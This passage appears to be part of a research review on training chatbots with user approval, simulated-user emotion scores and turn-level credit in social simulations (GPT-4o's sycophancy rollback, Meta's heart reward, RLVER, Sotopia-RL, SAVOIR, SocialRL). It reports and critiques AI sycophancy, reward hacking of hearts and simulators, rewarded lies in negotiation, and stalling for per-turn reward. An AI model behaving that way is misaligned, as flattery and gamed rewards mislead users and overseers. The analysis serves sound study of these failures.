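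By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early and announce even subtle updates. In its earlier account, OpenAI also said that it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

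Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, welcomed the explanation but thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Training for hearts

Meta has published figures for a similar reward. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety and varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered about a million prompts from real users.

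| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The two models trained on hearts became more cheerful, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and tended to end conversations. The one trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept writing. Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

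Very few users supplied this reward. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the 28% gain is roughly 280 extra hearts per million replies. Hearts were also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. In the training data, every reply without a heart counted as 0, so a user who took good advice about an apology and left to apologise was recorded the same way as one who gave up in disgust.

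As one remedy, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness. In the example of the two sisters, approval might count only for replies that score at least 0.78 on the primary signal. The flattering reply would then get no reward for its approval score of 0.90, and the candid reply would earn the higher reward. This works only if the primary signal scores the flattering reply lower than the candid one.

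### What people like and what it does to them

Even if every user rated every reply, the raters would be the people being flattered, and they would usually give their ratings before acting on the advice. Several recent experiments have tested whether people in that position prefer replies that agree with them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all the chosen posts, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the withdrawn update.

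In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In related experiments with invented conflicts, participants wrote a letter to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgment.

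However, the disagreeing chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Participants' ratings may therefore reflect dislike of its harshness as much as a preference for flattery. The published paper acknowledges that the experiments had no neutral condition, and explains that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement.

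In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot, which they made by having a second model remove validating language from the replies. In one study, 500 people had a short conversation with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging version, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to explain that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A reward based on this choice would therefore mostly teach a model to make people feel understood.

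Some of the harm seems to disappear with the neutral comparison. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other party in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from feeling in the right or being willing to apologise, so the result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that part of their effect came from the critical chatbot.

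A longer study, with 1,364 participants, found a different drawback. For three weeks, Americans talked through personal dilemmas with one of the three chatbots in 12 sessions, while a control group used none. Those with the agreeable version were less satisfied afterward with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood was no different. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance only as exploratory. They had also chosen topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship. Still, a thumbs-up pressed during the conversation could not have recorded an effect on the user's other relationships.

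### Sycophancy in newer models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. It was 18% when users had pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they had not. These rates aren't comparable with the 51% in the Reddit test, which used only cases where the community thought the poster was wrong.

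Anthropic then trained Claude on artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users push back. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles, so the reward didn't depend on whether a user would have liked them. To test the result, Anthropic had newer versions continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Many things change between versions, so Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to the new training data alone. The graders were also Claude models and might share blind spots with the models they graded.

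### Three rewards for a robot in a shopping mall

Approval is only one of the signals that a developer can collect from a live conversation. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared it with two others in a Japanese shopping mall. For 12 days, a 28-centimetre humanoid robot stood beside the floor map, gave directions and chatted with passers-by. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and concisely or in detail, which made six settings. The researchers ran the experiment separately with three rewards, each of them 1 or 0:

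- a rating of at least 6 out of 7 from the visitor, a high bar because visitors in earlier studies had rated generously;
- a proper closing to the conversation, with a farewell or thanks;
- at least two turns each by the robot and the visitor.

Visitors gave their ratings on a tablet. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched by camera and voted.

The robot chose its setting by Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option. Before each conversation, the software draws one rate at random from each range and uses the setting with the highest draw. A setting that succeeds gets used more often, while one with little data has a wide range and so gets an occasional second chance. Each reward had 480 interactions, the first 30 of them meant to try every setting five times. (For the two-turn reward, the researchers could analyse only 467.)

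| Speech setting | Visitor's rating: uses, success | Proper closing: uses, success | Two turns: uses, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 44, 41% | 96, 33% | 198, 60% |
| Slow, detailed | 39, 49% | 9, 0% | 8, 25% |
| Normal, concise | 98, 63% | 148, 39% | 99, 56% |
| Normal, detailed | 240, 61% | 105, 36% | 18, 50% |
| Fast, concise | 16, 38% | 114, 39% | 27, 44% |
| Fast, detailed | 43, 56% | 8, 0% | 117, 60% |

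With ratings as the reward, the robot came to speak at a normal pace and used the detailed version half the time. When the reward was for a proper closing, it mostly spoke concisely. When two turns were enough to earn the reward, it favoured slow, concise speech and, to a lesser degree, fast, detailed speech. Song and colleagues suggest that slow, brief answers left people room to ask more, while fast, detailed ones gave them more to respond to. The robot would also earn the two-turn reward if a visitor asked another question only because the first answer had been too short.

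The experiment supports the paper's title less strongly than the table suggests. Slow, detailed speech failed to produce a proper closing in its first five trials, and the robot then used it only four more times. Fast, detailed speech also failed in its first five trials. In a separate run, where the robot used all six settings about equally, these two led to a proper closing in 29% and 47% of conversations. Fast speech did best in that run on all three rewards, including ratings, where it succeeded more than 70% of the time. Song and colleagues did not treat the run as a fair comparison because it took place mostly on holidays, with different visitors. Still, its results leave it unclear how much of the difference between the three learned policies came from the rewards and how much from early luck and changing crowds.

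### Are users the only real authority?

One objection is that users are best placed to judge their own conversations. Han and colleagues argue that real users have goals and values that annotators following a company's guidelines don't represent. The evidence on raters partly supports them, because experts' empathy scores did not reliably predict whether recipients felt understood. It is also reasonable for people who want comfort after a quarrel to like being comforted. Participants in the three-week study felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot than to the neutral one, and a company should be slow to dismiss that.

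Users know how a conversation felt, but they can't judge everything in it. The person who quarrelled with their sister knows whether the reply was comforting but not whether she acted out of spite, and a chatbot that agrees she did has only their account to go on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looked for replies that could distort users' view of reality. These replies were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, and they most often validated what the user already believed. The sister also has to live with the consequences, but she can't rate the reply.

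Users may also change their minds about a response after rating it. *Who's in Charge?* reports that conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got better thumbs ratings than usual. Ratings were well below usual where users had evidently gone on to act against their own values. People who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so, and their thumbs-up then stays in the training data.

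OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would solve only part of this. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeable chatbot and kept finding it more helpful than the neutral one, so a final survey about the chatbot would still have favoured flattery. The downside appeared only when Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the rest of participants' social lives. Counting how many users return has a similar weakness, since people also wanted to return to the chatbot that told them they were right.

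Letting users choose a personality would respect the large minority who did not pick the agreeable version, but most of the others would presumably keep choosing it. A simulated user whose mood serves as the reward can rate every conversation, so the ratings no longer come only from people who choose to give them, but the score still comes from the user being comforted.

User feedback is safer to use as a warning than as a reward. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other things, when it recognised the problem two days after the launch, and it notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Developers can use thumbs-downs to find replies that people should examine, without training the model to get thumbs-ups.

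## RLVER: a simulated user's emotion as a reward

Unlike real users, a simulated user can rate every conversation and restart the same one as often as training requires. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent used a simulated user that keeps a running score of its character's mood, and turned that score into a reward. Training a small model this way raised its result on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

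### A character with a hidden intention

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a test of language models' social skills that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). Before any conversation starts, a language model is given a few personality traits, an age and three sentences that a character might say to friends, and it invents the character's name, job, hobbies and way of speaking. It then writes the background: what happened, who is in conflict with whom, and what the character has already tried.

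Each character's open goal is to have a heart-to-heart talk. Each also has a hidden intention, which the simulator may hint at but must not reveal. The background specifies in advance which kinds of reply suit that intention and improve the character's mood, and which kinds worsen it.

Wang and colleagues created 500 of these scenarios for training and 100 for testing, spread roughly evenly across eight hidden intentions. In 66 of the training scenarios, the character wants to hear that they are not at fault, and in another 66 they want a critical analysis of what went wrong. Other characters want to let their feelings out, get useful advice, or receive sincere praise for something they did.

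After each reply from the model in training, the simulator works out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking, how they feel about the reply, and by how many points, from −10 to +10, their emotion changes. The software adds the change to a score that runs from 0 to 100. The simulator then writes the character's answer, which has to match the new mood. A character who reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, and one whose score falls very low ends the conversation. Otherwise the conversation continues for up to ten turns (an appendix to the paper gives eight). The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

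### The same replies to two characters

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister about who should look after their father. Her emotion score starts at 40 (all scores in this example are invented), and the model replies four times. In one version she wants to hear that she is not at fault, and in the other she wants a critical analysis. Her answers and the model's later replies would differ between the two versions, but keeping the model's replies the same makes the scores easier to compare.

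| What the reply does | She wants to hear she is not at fault | She wants a critical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathises about the quarrel | +6, score 46 | +2, score 42 |
| Asks what each of them said | +2, score 48 | +4, score 46 |
| Suggests the sister felt abandoned | −8, score 40 | +9, score 55 |
| Points out how both made it worse | −7, score 33 | +8, score 63 |
| **Reward** | **0.33** | **0.63** |

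If the last two replies had taken her side, the first character might have given them 8 points each, for a reward of 0.64. Training would therefore teach the model to side with people who seem to want support and analyse the problem with those who seem to want analysis. The model needs real social skill to work out from hints which kind of person it is talking to. But bringing up the sister's point of view raises the reward only if the character wants to hear about it.

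### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model with no special training in emotional support. They used PPO and GRPO, each with and without requiring the model to write down its thoughts before every reply. They tested the trained models on the 100 new scenarios, which they call the Sentient Benchmark, on ordinary chat with simulated users, and on standard tests of mathematics (MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

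| Training | Sentient Benchmark | Conversations ending below 10 | Ordinary chat | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO, no written thoughts | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO, written thoughts | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO, no written thoughts | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO, written thoughts | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |

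The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, which scored 82.4. The gains were smaller in ordinary chat, where the same version remained about 21 points behind Gemini. The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. The largest drop in mathematics was 13 problems out of 500, and the programming scores rose slightly.

Written thoughts added 17.5 points under PPO but 3.7 under GRPO. The 3.7-point difference could be luck. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three training runs of a newer model with emotion rewards produced scores ranging from 70.0 to 73.8. Even the 17.5-point difference doesn't show that the written thoughts are the model's real reasons for its replies.

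Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 label the kinds of support in each reply. At the start of training, nearly everything the model tried, including empathy, lowered the simulated users' scores. The model learned to praise more and to respond to feelings the user had only implied. With PPO and written thoughts, responses to implied feelings became more than eight times as common. Advice stayed rare, but it began to raise scores instead of lowering them, which suggests that the model had learned something about when to offer it.

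### Harder characters made worse teachers

Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulated user, which never revealed its intention and responded well only to replies that addressed that intention directly. It reacted positively to 33% of sample replies, compared with 52% for the standard simulator.

Models trained with the demanding simulator did worse. With PPO and written thoughts, they scored 66.4 on the Sentient Benchmark, compared with 79.2 after standard training. Without written thoughts, they scored 19.8, compared with 61.7. Even when the demanding simulator ran the test, models trained with the standard one scored higher, with 59.6 against 44.7 in one comparison and 47.7 against 25.9 in the other. According to the researchers, a weak model rarely produces a reply that a reserved character likes, so it gets too little positive feedback to learn from.

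Wei and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. The researchers gave the characters 24 styles of behaviour, which varied in how openly the characters talked, how upset they were and how much they trusted the model. Using all the styles equally lowered the benchmark score from 72.0 to 69.4. Favouring styles with which the model succeeded in about half of its attempts raised the score to 79.2. Difficult characters can therefore be useful in training if the model already succeeds with them some of the time.

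### What "verifiable" means here

*RLVER*'s use of the word "verifiable" is open to dispute. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77 whether or not a program checks it, but no such fact underlies an emotion score of 63 for the woman who quarrelled with her sister, because she doesn't exist. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because no reply is the single right one.

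Wang and colleagues mean something weaker, that the scores are deterministic because the simulator derives each one by set steps from the character, the conversation and the character's goals. Adding up the changes is mechanical, but whether a reply deserves +8 or −8 still depends on a language model's judgement. The average results are at least repeatable. When Wei and colleagues tested the same untrained model three times, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points. Developers can also read the thoughts the simulator wrote for each change, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number.

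The hidden intention works a little like an answer key because it is set before the conversation begins. But a language model wrote it and also grades the replies against it, and the simulator can be consistently wrong about how a real person would feel.

Wang and colleagues defend the score by citing its strong correlation with established psychological measures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it had a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship such as that between counsellor and client, and 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally close the conversations were. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users and also gave both sets of ratings. For the questionnaire, it rated the thoughts it had written for the characters while working out their scores. We would expect a high correlation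 from a model that is consistent with itself, whether or not it understands people.

Two other checks are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues ran the test with four simulators, which ranked ten models similarly, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. They also showed four people 100 moments from conversations, along with the information the simulator had, and asked whether the character's emotion should go up or down. The simulator agreed with an individual annotator 85% of the time on average, more often than the annotators agreed with one another (78.5%). If rises and falls were equally common, the annotators' agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.57, close to the median for the experts in the empathy study. So the simulator seems good at predicting whether an emotion should rise or fall. The check didn't cover the size of the changes, and the annotators were predicting a character's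 feelings from a description that included the hidden intention.

These checks also used models that weren't trained to score well with the simulator, but RLVER trains its model to do so. By default, DeepSeek-V3 was the simulator in both training and testing. Although the test scenarios were new, part of the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 may come from the model learning what DeepSeek-V3's characters tend to like.

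Wang and colleagues argue that the variety of characters reduces this kind of reward hacking. It should at least stop the model from giving everyone the same comforting speech, because a character who wants criticism would give that speech a low score. But one model plays all the characters, and variety can't correct for any preferences they share as a result, such as favoring certain phrases.

### Comfort and candour

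The training prompt told the model that it was chatting with a friend and that its goal was "to improve your friend's mood" or to bring the two of them closer. The model is rewarded for candour only when the character wants it. Of the 500 characters, 132 wanted either critical analysis or help with self-reflection, twice as many as wanted to hear that they were not at fault. RLVER therefore doesn't reward flattery in every case, but the people who most need to hear criticism are often those who least want it.

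Wang and colleagues publish an example conversation about a boss who cut the user off in a meeting and said the user's idea lacked depth. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and support. The model trained with PPO and written thoughts praises the user's courage and describes speaking up as leadership, but never asks what the idea was. Many good friends would respond in much the same way, and the model does mention rethinking the approach. But the reward gave the model no incentive to find out whether the boss had a point.

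The version trained without written thoughts suggested meeting for a meal. The prompt had told it to play a friend, and a simulated user can't find out that the model is unable to meet.

A sycophantic model can also score high on this benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking of May 2025, the 26 March version of GPT-4o came first with 79.9, while the August 2024 version had scored 31.8. The March version came out a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. GPT-4o may well have become both better at comforting people and more inclined to flatter them. The score doesn't separate these two changes, because both improve the mood of a character who wants support.

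### Tests with other judges

Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, trained the newer Qwen3-8B with RLVER's reward as a comparison for their own method, so they had no incentive to make RLVER look good. DeepSeek-V3 again simulated the users and scored the conversations during training, but several of the tests used other judges.

| Test | Who judged | Before training | After training |
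|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark, 0 to 100 | DeepSeek-V3, as in training | 53.9 | 72.0 |
| EIBench | A different simulator, Qwen3-Max | −22.4 | −9.8 |
| ESC-Eval, 0 to 4 | A separate automatic scorer | 2.39 | 2.49 |
| Overall support, 0 to 4 | Three people | 2.3 | 3.0 |

*EIBench* (2026) tracks how upset the simulated user is and how the relationship is going, so it doesn't just repeat SAGE's score. The model improved on three of its four kinds of scenario and did slightly worse on the fourth, which tests charm. The human raters didn't know which model produced each conversation, and they agreed well with one another. These results are good evidence that RLVER teaches something that other judges value too. However, the gain on ESC-Eval was small, and the raters were reading conversations between a model and a simulated user. The empathy study found that outside readers can misjudge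 whether the person receiving support feels understood.

Wei and colleagues also show a conversation in which the training failed. The character is a young illustrator whose partner belittles her work, and her hidden intention is to have her art recognised and to reflect on the relationship. The RLVER model agrees with her angriest remarks about him, and her emotion score falls from 40 to 10. The researchers chose this example to show the advantages of their method, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But it does show that the simulator can lower the score when a model joins in a user's anger, at least when the character wants something else.

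### How lifelike simulated users are

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated and real users in customer service. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, and 31 language models did the same. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake they tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. They also rated the assistant too generously. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a later version of the model behind RLVER's characters.

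*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) describes the same problem in emotional support, where customers changing flights may not be a good guide to people in distress. Simulated help-seekers often explain themselves clearly and accept support within a few turns, so models look better than they would with someone who is withdrawn or volatile. More realistic characters would probably be harder to please, and RLVER's results suggest that this could slow training unless developers choose the difficulty carefully.

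Simulators are better at comparing models overall than at predicting what one person will like. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries to talk to four models, without knowing which was which, about topics that included their own emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants put the models in roughly the right order, but they matched individual judgements much less well than people's own consistency would allow. They were also far more like one another than the real participants were.

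A benchmark may only need to rank models in the right overall order. GRPO needs finer judgements because it compares four attempts to comfort the same simulated user.

Researchers are trying to build more faithful simulators. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to match a person's stance and emotion as well as their wording. In one test, 111 people wrote replies to online posts and then saw simulated versions of their replies from three models. HumanLM's version was the most similar 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. That is progress, but a simulated user could still easily like a reply that the real person would not.

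Kirk and colleagues' design could test RLVER more directly. People could talk to the models from before and after training about their own troubles, without knowing which model was which, and rate both conversations again a week later.

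## Sotopia-RL and SocialRL: dividing one score among the turns of a conversation

RLVER gives each conversation a single reward, so under GRPO a clumsy opening gets the same training signal as the apology that made up for it. Working out which turns helped or hurt the result is called credit assignment. Several research groups have worked on this problem in Sotopia, a simulated social world where two characters want different things from each other.

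### Two characters with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 90 scenarios and 40 characters with jobs, personalities and secrets. In one scenario, a seller asks $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. A language model plays each character. On each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns.

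An LLM judge then reads the whole conversation and scores each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse |
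| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | Money or other advantages gained or lost |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave secrets away |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |

Researchers usually report the goal score and the average of all seven scores. That average cannot exceed 5.7, so an average of 3.8 is better than it sounds. They also report results separately for a hard set of 14 scenarios.

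Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores on 200 conversations. They found GPT-4 a usable substitute for human judges on goals, material benefit and relationships, but it did worse on other dimensions. For characters played by models, its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.33 for knowledge and 0.22 for secrets.

### What one final score leaves out

Suppose the seller of the chair chats about its history, claims that another buyer is coming at noon, and offers free delivery. The buyer pays $90, and the judge gives the seller a goal score of 9. We can't tell from that score which remark persuaded the buyer. The claim about the other buyer may have been a lie, and the chat about the chair's history may have helped only by keeping the buyer on the patio.

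Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SOTOPIA-RL* that social tasks differ from mathematics and programming, where a correct result usually requires correct steps. A lie that works is a more serious problem than a sum that comes out right by luck, because the lie may keep working.

Their experiments show that a single score for a whole conversation is a poor training signal. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate conversations between two copies of GPT-4o scored 6.76 for goals on the hard set. Further training that gave every turn the conversation's goal score lowered this to 5.61.

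### Credit by hindsight: Sotopia-RL

Sotopia-RL divides the score after the conversation is over. GPT-4o reads the full transcript along with one character's goal, and gives each of that character's turns an attribution *A* between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. If *G* is the conversation's score, the turn's reward is

*r* = *G* × *A*

If the seller's three turns have attributions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and *G* is 9, their rewards are 1.8, 8.1 and 4.5. The claim about another buyer gets the highest reward. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider only how critical a turn was, not its quality, so the claim would get 8.1 even if it were false.

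The method then rescales each dimension's rewards to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. The result depends heavily on which set of rewards the lowest and highest come from. The table compares the successful sale with a failed one that has the same attributions but a *G* of 2. The last two columns assume that rewards across all training conversations run from 0 to 10.

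| Turn | *A* | Reward if *G* = 9 | Reward if *G* = 2 | Rescaled within either conversation | Rescaled across all, *G* = 9 | Rescaled across all, *G* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's history | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Another buyer | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Free delivery | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

If rewards are rescaled within a single conversation, *G* cancels out because it multiplies every term. The most important turn of a failed negotiation then earns as much as the most important turn of a successful one, so the reward no longer depends on whether the seller succeeded. Rescaling across all conversations keeps the difference. The formula in *SOTOPIA-RL* appears to cover only the turns of one conversation, but the paper's stated aim is to give less weight to turns in failed conversations, which requires rescaling across all conversations.

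Multiplying by *G* is also awkward for relationships, where the score can be negative. If a quarrel ends with a relationship score of −3, a turn with an attribution of 0.9 gets −2.7. That is fair if 0.9 means the turn caused most of the damage, but not if it means the turn was the kindest. GPT-4o is instructed to judge how important each turn was, but the instructions also tie high scores on the relationship dimension to improvement, so 0.9 could mean either.

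Sotopia-RL rescales the rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge, then averages them with equal weights. These labels depend on what happened later in the conversation, which the model doesn't know while it is talking. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that sees only the conversation so far and a possible next turn, and predicts the label. Because its training penalises squared errors, its best prediction is the average label for similar turns. If a bluff sometimes sells the chair and sometimes drives the buyer away, the prediction falls between the labels for those two outcomes.

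The last step is single-turn GRPO, which samples 16 possible next turns from a given point in a conversation, scores them with the reward model and compares them with one another. It never generates the rest of the conversation, so training takes less compute, but the reward model has to predict how each turn would affect what follows.

Yu and colleagues compared several ways of making the reward. In these tests, the imitation model played the other character.

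| Reward | Goal score, hard set |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The full goal score for every turn | 5.61 |
| The full goal score for one decisive turn | 6.64 |
| The goal score divided so that the shares add up to it | 6.74 |
| Goal score × attribution | 7.21 |
| Relationship score × attribution | 7.24 |
| Knowledge score × attribution | 6.93 |
| Average of the last three | 7.81 |

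Models trained only to build relationships achieved their goals about as well as models trained to achieve goals. In many of these scenarios, being pleasant may be a good way to get what you want. The judge may also score likeable characters higher on every measure.

The trained model scored much higher when GPT-4o labelled each turn after seeing the whole transcript (7.81) than when GPT-4o saw only the preceding conversation (6.69).

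With GPT-4o playing the other character, Sotopia-RL scored 7.17 on the hard set and 8.31 on the full set, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on the full set, at 8.42. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reached 7.50 on the hard set by having the model reason before speaking. Yu and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because that model writes more than 640 tokens per turn on average.

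Different language models gave similar attributions, with correlations above 0.7. Four people who labelled 20 conversations agreed with one another at 0.72 to 0.93 and with GPT-4o at 0.64 to 0.77. GPT-4o therefore seems to divide credit roughly as a human reader would. But human readers can only guess whether the buyer would have paid $90 without the remark about noon, so their agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

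### Testing turns by leaving them out: SAVOIR

One way to find out what a turn contributed is to remove it and see how the conversation goes. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The software keeps some of a character's turns and the replies to them, and deletes the rest. Two language models continue the conversation from there, and a judge scores how it ends. A turn's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the expected score, averaged over every order in which the turns could be added to the conversation.

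In one of the paper's examples, a turn adds 1.2 when it joins first, 0.8 or 1.0 when it joins second, and 0.6 when it joins last. Two of the six possible orders put it first and two put it last, so its average value is (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 6 = 0.9. Even eight turns allow 256 combinations, so SAVOIR samples 98 of them, plays each out twice and estimates the values from the results.

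This is closer to an experiment than asking GPT-4o for its opinion, although deleting turns can leave odd conversations in which a character refines an offer nobody has made. The final rescaling also discards useful information. In another example, Mia wants to finish a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia's four turns raise the expected score from 5.0 to 8.0, with shares of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3. SAVOIR rescales these shares to run from 0 to 10 within the conversation, giving 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. Mia's last turn helped a little but gets 0, as a harmful remark might. If all four turns had helped a tenth as much, they would have received the same rewards.

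SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the hard set with GPT-4o as the other character. Feng and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement on Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 when they ran it. But Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL, and 7.39 in a separate comparison of partners. Sotopia-RL's results vary so much that the two methods are hard to tell apart on this test.

### Learning from whole conversations: SocialRL

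Sotopia-RL trains on one turn at a time. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) instead waits until each conversation is finished before updating the model. It uses PPO, whose value network estimates before each turn how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring. If the buyer's answer makes a sale look more likely than before, the estimate rises, and the seller's last turn gets credit even though the sale is still several turns away. Later surprises also affect that turn's credit, but with less weight the later they come. With the paper's settings, a surprise six turns later has about 54% of the weight of an immediate one.

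The model is rewarded for each turn and for the final result. A second language model scores every turn on six dimensions:

- goal advancement, or whether the turn brings the character closer to the private goal;
- strategic positioning, such as knowing when to hold firm or make an offer;
- relational attunement, meaning tact and attention to the other person's feelings;
- persona consistency;
- contextual coherence, or whether the turn follows from what came before;
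- turn quality, which covers being concise and natural.

For each dimension, the scoring model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria to suit the situation, and the score is the share of criteria that the turn meets. It reads the turn first, then writes the criteria and applies them in the same step, so it may judge two possible replies to the same remark by different criteria. A model trained on these scores can also learn to meet the criteria without becoming more tactful.

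The scoring model also classifies the conversation as being at an early, middle or late stage and sets the weights to match. Building rapport gets more weight in early turns and pursuing the goal gets more in middle turns, while the weights for late turns balance a proper ending with the relationship. For example, a friendly but vague turn might meet half of the criteria for goal advancement and strategy and all of the other criteria. Under a hand-set schedule that the researchers tested for comparison, it would score 0.90 early in the conversation and 0.73 near the end.

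The turn's reward is 0.3 times this score, and the last turn also gets the full reward for the outcome. If each turn scores 0.8 and success is worth 1, four additional turns earn 0.96, nearly as much as success, before the discount for later rewards. This gives the model a reason to keep talking after it could have closed the deal. The criteria for turn quality penalise needless stalling, which should limit the problem.

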